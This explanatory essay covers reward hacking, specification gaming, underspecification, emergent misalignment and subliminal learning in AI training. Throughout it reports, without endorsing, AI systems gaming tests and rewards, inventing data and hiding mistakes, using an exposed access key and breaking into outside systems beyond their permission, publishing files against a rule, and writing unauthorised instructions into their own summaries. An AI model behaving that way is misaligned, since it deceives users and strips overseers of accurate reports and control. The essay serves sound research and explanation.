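RobertM sharply criticised this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He objected that the measure is a ratio and so has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would score as highly incoherent even though it was hardly ever wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent. He also argued that the abstract emphasised the few settings in which larger models were less coherent, although in most experiments coherence had stayed the same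 or improved with size. Replying under the post, members of the team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and they revised the wording. They stood by the finding on length, which they call extremely robust, and still thought it better for a model's rare errors to be scattered than to serve a consistent goal.

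*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers an explanation for the finding on length that has nothing to do with the models. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a longer argument can make a case for more of them. Long reasoning would then be associated with scattered answers, whoever was reasoning. The division at the median does not rule this out, so although the correlation is well supported, its cause is open. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* also argues that the single score combines at least three kinds of failure that call for different remedies.

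One commenter pointed out that good players often randomise on purpose, as in poker, and would look incoherent by this measure. That would be a serious flaw if the researchers had scored actions, but for the software tasks they scored results, so two different repairs that pass the same tests count as the same. On those tasks the measure does distinguish skill from noise. For open-ended safety questions, they had no right answer to compare with and could only measure how much the replies differed, so a high figure there may reflect only variety.

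Repetition helps when errors are scattered. Hägele and colleagues took 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups. The variance fell in proportion to group size, up to the largest they tried, 32, while the bias did not change. But a system can't send an email or delete a file 32 times and average the results. Repetition also doesn't help with errors that are the same each time, and the researchers expect one source of these, a mismatch between the training goal and the intended goal, to last. They chose tasks where they believed the two goals matched. Where the goals differ, they worry that the mismatch will come to dominate, because the other kinds of error would shrink towards zero as models improve.

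## When the stated goal differs from the intended one

A system can surprise its makers without any noise in its answers and without much skill, if they gave it the wrong goal. Let V stand for what the designers value and U for what they can write down or measure. The trouble arises in four steps:

1. The designers want a machine that does well on V. For example, they want software that works.
2. No computer can calculate V, so they write a specification U that usually rises and falls with it, such as the number of tests that the software passes.
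3. A search procedure tries many candidates and keeps those with the highest U. The candidates may be designs, strategies or settings of a neural network's parameters.
4. Some candidates score high because they are good. Others score high because they are among the cases where U and V part. The procedure keeps both kinds, since U is the only information it has.

Designers usually choose the stated goal with ordinary candidates in mind, and for those it may track the intended goal very well. But a search also reaches candidates that no designer would have thought of, and nobody has checked whether the stated goal still tracks the intended one for those.

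Specification gaming means satisfying the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. When the stated goal is a training reward, researchers call this reward hacking. Economists describe a related problem with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to raise it. Wiener described much the same problem when he warned about machines that do exactly what we asked.

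### How much value a high score brings

The simplest model treats the score as the true value plus an error:

U = V + error

Suppose that V and the error are independent, and that both follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean zero. Zero is then the value of an average candidate. Among candidates that score *u*, the expected value is

expected V = *u* × var(V) / (var(V) + var(error))

where var is the variance. The fraction is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in value. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a candidate with a score of 4 has an expected value of 2.

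This happens because a candidate can reach 4 in many ways, such as a value of 4 with no error or a value of 2 with an error of 2. If both variances are 1, the second combination is about 55 times as likely as the first, because two moderate deviations are more likely than one extreme deviation.

About one candidate in 430 scores 4 or more, so a search through a few hundred will probably find one. A much longer search might find a score of 8, with an expected value of 4. The longer search doubles the expected value, but it also doubles the gap between score and expected value, from 2 to 4. So the longer the computer searches, the more someone who trusts the score will overestimate the winner. A more accurate score narrows the gap. With an error variance of one quarter, a score of 4 has an expected value of 3.2 instead of 2.

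This fairly comforting result depends on the errors following a normal curve, under which huge errors almost never happen. Suppose the score is exactly right for 999 candidates in 1,000, and the other one sets off a fault that adds 10 points. A score of 3 is then almost certainly accurate, and the candidate's expected value is 3. But a true value of 10 would turn up less than once in 10²³ candidates, so a candidate that scores 10 almost certainly set off the fault. Its expected value is about zero, so the candidate with the best score in the search is expected to be no better than one picked at random.

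A distribution has heavy tails when very large outcomes, though rare, are far more common than under a normal curve. If the errors have heavy tails and the values do not, the expected value first rises with the score and then falls back towards the average, because at extreme scores a huge error is a more likely explanation than great merit. Beyond the score at which expected value peaks, more searching makes the winner worse.

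Even so, the worst expected result in this model is an average candidate, which is disappointing and possibly a waste of money, but no worse than not searching. A result can be actively harmful only if the designers value something that U leaves out and that a candidate can use up to raise its score. For example, a delivery robot might be scored on *x*, the number of parcels it delivers in an hour. Its owner also cares about breakages, which the score ignores. If breakages reduce the robot's value to the owner by *x*²/8, that value is *x* − *x*²/8.

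| Parcels per hour (the score) | Cost of breakages | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 12 | 18 | −6 |

If a robot is scored on how many parcels it handles an hour, and it breaks more of them as it speeds up, a higher score is better for its owner only up to a point, which in this example is four parcels an hour. Beyond eight, the owner would be better off without the robot, even though its score keeps rising. If breakages didn't depend on speed, optimizing for speed would leave them at their usual level and do no harm.

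### Evolved creatures, an evolved circuit and a boat

Some of the oldest examples come from digital evolution, in which a program scores a population of random candidates with a "fitness function", copies the best ones with small random changes, and repeats this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who ran such experiments.

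In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored each one by its average speed over the ground in ten seconds. He hoped they would develop limbs or a snake-like crawl, but instead some grew tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some of these also somersaulted to keep moving.

GenProg, an evolutionary program that repairs faulty software, scores each candidate repair by the number of tests it passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how well a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and it and other equally broken programs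 then received perfect scores.

An evolved system of lenses did twice as well as two designs that other researchers thought were probably the best, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which the formal problem allowed. Lehman and colleagues attribute such cases to knowledge that experts take for granted, because a solution can be so ridiculous that nobody thinks to exclude it.

Lehman and colleagues chose the stories as a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions, so the stories can't be used to estimate how often such surprises happen. They do think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what experimenters meant to select for and what they actually selected for. They also warn that these outcomes seem obvious in hindsight, just as it is easy to see that a tower will fall once someone has said so.

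The best-known surprise in evolved hardware is harder to classify. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an evolutionary program to configure 100 logic cells on a reconfigurable chip. He tested each circuit on the real chip and scored it by how well its output voltage separated two tones, of 1,000 and 10,000 cycles a second. Many people thought the task was impossible because the circuit had no clock and each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the tones' periods were about 100,000 times longer. After some 4,100 generations, the best circuit separated the tones with no visible fault.

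Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered by holding their outputs constant, one after another, and seeing whether the circuit got worse. It got worse for some cells that had no wired path to the output. These cells probably affected their neighbours in some other way, and he suggested that they did so through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

The surprise was how the circuit worked. It separated the tones, as Thompson wanted, and he had deliberately left evolution free to use any physical behavior of the silicon. U and V agreed on his chip. They might not agree for a manufacturer who wanted a design that works on every chip of that type, since all the scores came from one corner of one chip.

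*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the points would reflect the goal. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and went backwards, according to Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025), but still scored about 20% more than human players.

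The learning had worked correctly, because circling was the better strategy under that score. Google DeepMind (2020) classed the points as a "shaping" reward, which rewards an agent for steps on the way to a goal, and noted that such rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest form of a potential-based reward, each position has a number, and the reward for a move is the new position's number minus the old one's. A boat that returns to where it started therefore gets a total reward of zero, however many laps it did.

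### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

Developers now train language models on programming tasks using much the same score as GenProg, the number of tests passed. The mechanism can operate again after training, when a coding agent is given a score to raise and many steps to try different approaches.

*EvilGenie* (2025) tested three companies' coding agents and found reward hacking in all of them. It was far more common when the problem description was ambiguous, so some of it may come from agents misreading what the user wanted. But all three also hacked on unambiguous problems.

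*SpecBench* (2026) reports results for three models on two sets of tasks. Kernel-Bench requires fast code for graphics processors, and ALE-Bench consists of hard optimisation problems. The models hacked in 78.5% of cases on Kernel-Bench and 44.1% on ALE-Bench. On Kernel-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 hacked most often (84.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex least often (70.5%), but GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest average gap between its score and its real performance, so ranking these two models by number of hacks alone would be misleading. The gap also widened as the agents were allowed more steps, as the simple model predicts for a longer search.

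*BAITBENCH* (2026) tested seven agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts that they could take instead of doing the work. Two judges decided whether each final solution was a hack, and they said yes in 57.1% of their decisions. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6, with five of the seven agents above 50%. Agents hacked less when the dataset was larger.

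These percentages describe what agents do when a shortcut is available, so they aren't rates for everyday work. They also depend on what counts as a hack. In one group of BAITBENCH tasks, where the data contained no pattern to learn, the rate was only 16.3%. Agents often looked at the test answers there too, but under the judges' instructions, looking counted as a hack only if the submitted solution used those answers.

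*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known loopholes into text-based games so that a program can detect each use of one without relying on a judge's opinion. It also cites earlier work in which hacking alone was enough to solve some of the main benchmarks almost perfectly, so a high score on such a benchmark does not necessarily mean that the model can do the tasks.

### OpenAI's disclosures of September 2026

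OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning conduct by its models during training or testing. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's caution that these are individual instances and do not show how often misalignment occurs. They are still useful here for seeing how much of such conduct the mechanism explains.

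The difference between stated and intended goals explains one case very well. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes a model that had to find the names of lakes larger than 5 million square metres and support its answer with a citation from the web. It found the right lakes but had no page to cite, so it posted its own answer online to use as the source. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* reports that the citation failed even though the upload worked. People ask for a citation because they want evidence from someone other than the author, and a page the model wrote itself doesn't provide that, even if it is cited in the correct form.

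In another case, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used, without permission, an access key that someone had accidentally exposed. When it still could not find the figures, it made them up and attributed them to the source in the request. Inventing the figures fits the mechanism if the model's training rewarded answers that looked complete, but the published accounts do not describe the scoring. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself with instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Hiding a mistake raises a score only when the score depends on what a grader can see, and the published accounts do not describe the scoring in this case either.

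The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes a group of agents that had to complete a workbook together using only local files. They struggled to share files, and one of them put the files on the public internet. The designers had stated this rule, but the score may not have reflected it if it counted only a finished workbook.

The mechanism explains less about the other two cases. In one, some models used an internal software store as a message board. Their messages may well have helped them score, as when agents on a hijacked wiki swapped tips for cheating in evaluations (Fortune, 2026). But a wrong score does not explain how they came to cooperate. In the other, an unreleased model added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote to continue its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. *OpenAI shares new cases of 'concerning behaviour' in its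 AI* (Kitson, 2026) quotes one that recommended being "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". It is hard to think of a score that this sentence would raise, and OpenAI saw no later change in the model's behaviour.

### Whether a better score solves the problem

An engineer could reply that all the clear cases are bugs in a score, and that people fix bugs. Much of the record supports this reply. Sims let his creatures settle before he measured their speed, so falling over no longer raised their scores. GenProg's users changed its scores or banned certain behaviour, and it eventually produced properly repaired programs. Thompson found that circuits which passed their input straight to the output could get a small score, and that evolution got stuck on them. He adjusted two constants in the scoring formula so that these circuits scored zero, and the experiment then worked.

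In one experiment, simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous. Some of the networks controlling them did very well while ignoring what the food looked like, because edible and poisonous food always alternated. The researchers removed this exploit by shuffling the order. Lehman and colleagues add that exploits like this are an easy way to find faults in a simulator that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

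Other fixes led to new failures. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, so he scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that did not move. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest, and some creatures' results improved almost tenfold. This looked like a success until he watched them and saw a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled forward and swung its foot into the air instead of jumping.

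A group of physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm used it to find arrangements with very low energy. The first result had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke another law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He first tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment, but organisms evolved that used their speed-raising abilities only some of the time, so some of them still passed. He finally succeeded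 by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the environment where the organisms lived.

That last fix worked because Ofria could measure what he cared about, the copying rate, as a number in a computer's memory. This made U nearly the same as V. The developers of a chat assistant have no such number for whether an answer was honest or a repair will last, so they can improve the score but cannot close the gap between U and V. Heavy tails also make improvement harder to judge, because a change that shrinks the everyday errors may leave the rare enormous one in place.

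For language models, the results so far are modest. *BAITBENCH* tested a prompt that drew agents' attention to whether their results would be valid, which lowered the rate of hacking by about 6 percentage points from a base above 50%. *SpecBench* tested retrospection, in which an agent looks back over its work. It varied retrospection with a setting called *p* and also tested a version labelled "Significant".

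| Setting | Hacking on Kernel-Bench | Hacking on ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No retrospection | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| *p* = 0.1 | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| *p* = 0.15 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| *p* = 0.2 | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| "Significant" | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The version that helped most on one set of tasks did the most damage on the other. On Kernel-Bench, the benefit appeared at 0.15 but not at 0.1 or 0.2. That pattern is odd for a real effect, so the benefit may be partly chance.

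*EvilGenie* found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer and more capable ones hacked less, on both ambiguous and unambiguous problems. This trend is the most encouraging evidence, and developers can apparently reduce hacking. But the benchmark stayed the same while the models improved, and a model that can solve a problem has less need to cheat on it, so the trend might not hold on tasks that are hard for the newer models. The high rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on BAITBENCH, a different and later test, are another reason for caution.

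Each of these repairs began when someone noticed a problem. Krcah had to watch his creatures to see it, because their scores didn't show it. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could read notes in which the model had written instructions to conceal its mistakes, and Hürriyet Daily News reports that the model often followed them. Without the notes, its developers would have had to find the mistakes by checking the model's work.

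## How training produces behaviour nobody chose

Training can give a model habits that nothing rewards, even when the examples and scores looked sensible to the people who chose them. One OpenAI model, for example, wrote unauthorised instructions into summaries of its own work. A badly written score can explain only behaviour that earns points, so it does not account for habits like this.

Developers choose the data, the network's structure and how its outputs are scored, but training sets the parameters, which determine the model's behaviour. A company that wants polite replies can supply polite examples or reward politeness, but it then has to check what the model learned.

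In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI is "grown more than designed". He meant that a model is mostly the product of one simple optimisation step, repeated a huge number of times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole model works. He described OpenAI's large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company. He also wrote that no satisfactory theory of generalisation exists, and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI.

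Generalisation can be uneven even within a single episode. Pachocki reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they kept to a limit against manipulating people to gain access. But they did other things that were out of scope and went against values OpenAI had taught them in other settings.

The Chinese opinion piece *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Frightened by Silicon Valley's Calls to Brake AI", Huxiu, 2026) objects that the word "grown" shifts responsibility away from developers. It argues that people control the error formula, the data, the optimiser and when training stops, and that gradient descent is not like a seed sprouting. It also argues that people can control things they cannot interpret, and that Pachocki turned a gap in present knowledge into a claim that AI is unknowable in principle.

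The point about responsibility is fair, since a farmer who picks the seed and the soil is responsible for the crop. But developers can control what goes into training without knowing what will come out. The last charge is based on a misreading of Pachocki, who claimed only that nobody has a good theory now or is likely to have one soon.

### Networks that pass the same test

Suppose a program has to estimate a patient's temperature from two thermometers, which agreed on every patient in the training data. It calculates

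estimate = w₁ × (first reading) + w₂ × (second reading)

and training sets the two weights. Any pair that adds up to 1 gives perfect answers, both in training and on new patients for whom the thermometers agree. Then the second thermometer breaks and reads 0 for a patient whose temperature is 38 °C.

| w₁ | w₂ | Error while both thermometers work | Estimate after the second one breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
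| 1 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 19 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A tester with only the old data cannot tell these three programs apart, and the developers never chose which one they would get.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of this problem. Developers usually test a finished network on data they held back from training. Many different networks typically come close to the lowest achievable average error on data of that kind. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return any of them. If the developers check only the average error, which network they get depends on details that nobody considered important.

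Underspecification differs from the case in which the training data reward the wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network that diagnosed skin lesions by relying heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink did help predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so any network that made the best use of those pictures would have the same defect. With underspecification, two networks trained in the same way can have different defects.

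To look for it, the team trained networks several times with the same data and design, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting parameters. They then ran stress tests, such as scoring groups of patients separately or corrupting the images. The networks did about equally well on ordinary held-out data but differed on the stress tests. The team found this in every application they studied, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

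A modern chat assistant has far more parameters than these networks, and people use it in far more situations that its training did not cover, so the problem is probably at least as large there. D'Amour and colleagues also found reason to believe that developers can impose an extra requirement without losing accuracy on ordinary data, but this helps only with requirements the developers think of.

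### The goblins

A harmless habit in OpenAI's models, overusing the words "goblin" and "gremlin", shows how a developer's choice can lead to a result nobody wanted. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so researchers began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not look especially alarming.

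The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in replies from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Nerdy came with instructions to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its replies used the word about 78 times as often per reply as the rest ((66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78).

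The instructions called for playfulness but did not mention goblins. To find the source of the word, researchers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher, so OpenAI had been rewarding the words without knowing it.

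So far this is a familiar gap between a score and its purpose. But OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, and the habit also grew without them. The researchers tracked both conditions over training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. One network with one set of parameters writes all the replies, so a change that makes a word likelier in one setting can make it likelier elsewhere. OpenAI describes a loop that can then strengthen the habit:

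1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
3. The word appears more often in the answers that the model produces during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

By the fourth step, the habit can persist without the reward because it is in the training data. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

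OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

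OpenAI bases its account on score comparisons and timing. It does not describe repeating the training without the faulty reward, so the loop is a well-supported explanation that nobody has fully tested. The delay in finding the cause is easier to establish. Several months passed between the first measurement and the discovery of the cause, and another model went into training in that time, even though the symptom was a conspicuous word that anyone could search for.

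### A lesson in bad code

The goblins were harmless, but training on a narrow task can also make a model behave harmfully. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the replies did not warn them. Afterwards the model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice. Broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

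Fine-tuning of any kind can disturb a model, so Betley's team also trained models on two comparison sets.

| Training set | What the user asks for | What the reply contains | Broad misalignment in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary code | Code with a security hole, no warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same ordinary code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose such as a class | The same code as in the insecure set | No |

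The educational set is the more informative control because it contains the same bad code. The difference in behaviour came from something about giving that code to a user who had not asked for it. Betley's team suggested that innocent intentions can explain the replies in the educational set, but that those in the insecure set are hard to explain without malice.

How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the team picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had registered in advance. The lower figure is a better guide to the size of the effect, though it would still be an alarming rate of malicious replies in a product.

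In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and extended it. They wrote requests for advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and generated correct and incorrect replies to each. Training a model on the incorrect replies from any one field produced broad misalignment. When a user asked for quick ways to get money, a model trained only to give bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice.

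Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, rewarding a reasoning model called o3-mini for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries much less information than a fine-tuning example, which contains a whole reply and might pass on a hostile tone from the model that wrote it. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because so little information was enough, the researchers suggest that training drew on something the model already contained.

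### Why the lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment can be seen as a case of underspecification. "Put security holes in code" and "harm the user whenever possible" both fit the 6,000 examples, and the developers would notice the difference only if they asked the model about something other than code. Underspecification alone does not explain why training so often arrives at the broader rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Soligo and colleagues in which the general solution was more stable than the narrow one and easier for training to reach.

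The best-known explanation is based on the characters in pretraining text. Some of them are villains, so the network already has parameters that help it continue a villain's speech. A small change that makes villainous text more likely in general will also make insecure code more likely, and this may be easier than building a new rule that applies only to code.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after the harmful fine-tuning. They then added each of these to the original model's activity and recorded what it wrote. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Increasing one of them, which they named the "toxic persona", made the original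 model misbehave, and reducing it made the misaligned models behave better.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening a single feature. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. "Persona" is a researcher's label for a pattern of numbers and doesn't mean the model has a personality in the human sense.

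A rival explanation is that further fine-tuning might make a model forget the harmlessness training it received after pretraining, so that it goes back to behaving like the pretrained model. Schreiber and Goldstein have some evidence for this, since the models that started out best aligned deteriorated most. Other results fit less well. Wang and colleagues produced about as much misalignment by fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training and so had little to forget. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions on two large sets of questions. Most of the models had clearly different harmlessness scores from their pretrained versions, and the correlation between the scores was only about 0.3. Forgetting may contribute, but it is unlikely to be the whole cause.

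### Cheating that spreads, and a remedy

Unlike a dataset of 6,000 treacherous replies, reward hacking can enter a product's ordinary training without anyone intending it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a study of reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for its released models. They found that learning to cheat on coding tasks led to wider misalignment.

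Their remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that reward hacks are allowed on this task. The model still cheats, but because it has permission, the cheating is no sign of bad character, just as in Betley's educational set. The developers later leave the instruction out. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this method substantially reduced emergent misalignment in Anthropic's experiments, and Anthropic has used it in production.

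Later experiments provide evidence that the danger is real and that the remedy works. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), misalignment rose when the model began to hack its reward and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. Models trained with an inoculating instruction scored about as well as those that never hacked. A model trained on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour expressed this belief even under hostile questioning, but the belief did not protect it from misalignment. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two small models exploited a loophole almost every time while an inoculating instruction was present and almost never once the researchers removed it.

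Reward hacking does not always lead to broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found none when they studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, though they did see more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The outcome probably depends on the model, the tasks and what the researchers count as broad, but nobody has worked out how.

### Traits hidden in numbers

In all these cases a person could at least have seen the bad examples in the data. Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, removes even that. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) sets out the procedure:

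1. Take a language model and give one copy an instruction such as "You love cats." This copy is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as continuing a list of numbers, and discard any reply that refers to cats.
3. Take a second copy of the original model, without the instruction, and fine-tune it on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

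After training, the student names cats more often, although its training data contained only numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", and notes that researchers have found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and two smaller open models.

The teacher and the student start as the same model, and a simplified calculation shows why this condition should matter. Suppose a network's output for an input *x* is θ·*x*, the sum of its parameters θ each multiplied by the matching part of *x*. The student has parameters θ, and the teacher has θ + *d*, where *d* is the small change that gave it a trait. Their outputs differ by *d*·*x*. A step of gradient descent that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by

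η (*d*·*x*) *x*

where η is a small positive number. The part of this change that points in the direction of *d* is proportional to (*d*·*x*)², which is never negative. So imitating the teacher on any input, whatever its subject, moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. If the student had started with quite different parameters, the gap between the outputs would mostly reflect the difference between the two models, and the step could just as well point away from *d*. Real networks are not this simple, and in the cat experiment the teacher differs by an instruction instead of by its parameters, so the calculation is only a guide.

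The numbers must carry some trace of the trait, and researchers have begun to find it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tracked the transfer of a preference for dogs in small models over the course of pretraining. As the transfer became stronger, the teacher's choice of first number became less varied. Students may also pick up more than the preference the teacher was told to have. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with one favourite often became more likely to give related answers, which a test for the original trait alone would miss.

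The goblin loop shows that companies train models on text that other models wrote. OpenAI could filter out mentions of goblins because it knew which word to look for, but a filter for the word "cat" removes nothing from a list of numbers.

### What the sceptics say

Much of this evidence comes from artificial set-ups, and more realistic data tend to have weaker or less clear-cut effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was also slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some, which is hard to explain if the misalignment comes from malice in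 the data.

*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence across this field, makes the same point with experiments in which models were fine-tuned on harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) met the usual definition of emergent misalignment, as did 47 of 1,039 (4.52%) after training on scatological ones. An earlier study that used deliberately insecure code reported 4.01%. Either harmless data can also make a model malicious, or a rate of around 5% partly reflects something other than malice, such as a general disturbance of the model's behaviour.

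The rate is a crude measure. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it depends on which model acts as judge, where the researchers set the threshold, and which questions they ask. It can also reflect a loss of ability rather than a change in conduct. When the researchers scored eight kinds of behaviour separately, models with similar overall rates had quite different profiles, and some models with low overall rates showed large shifts in a single behaviour. So a low rate does not prove the sceptics right either.

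Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, fine-tuning GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and comparing each with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, as Betley's team had found. Only two of the open models, each with over 200 billion parameters, became misaligned consistently. Three more did so with only one of the two random seeds.

They also found that the models usually learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a large Chinese model, alignment held until step 8 of about 40, by which time the model had learned 93% of the task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training before misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90% of the task performance. They conclude that emergent misalignment is a preventable result of training for too long.

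That conclusion fits insecure code better than it fits their other experiment, in which they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned, and stopping training early never prevented this while preserving at least 90% of task performance. Larger models were worse affected in both experiments (the correlation between size and severity was 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medicine), which is a concern for the largest systems. Early stopping also requires a test that detects the problem, and developers have to suspect a problem before they write a test for it.

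The most practical objection is that the damage is easy to undo. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to repair a model trained on insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first saw an even faster recovery. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They conclude that the whole phenomenon is brittle, but their result also somewhat weakens the case that repair is easy. Both conclusions are tentative because they tested mainly one model of moderate size.

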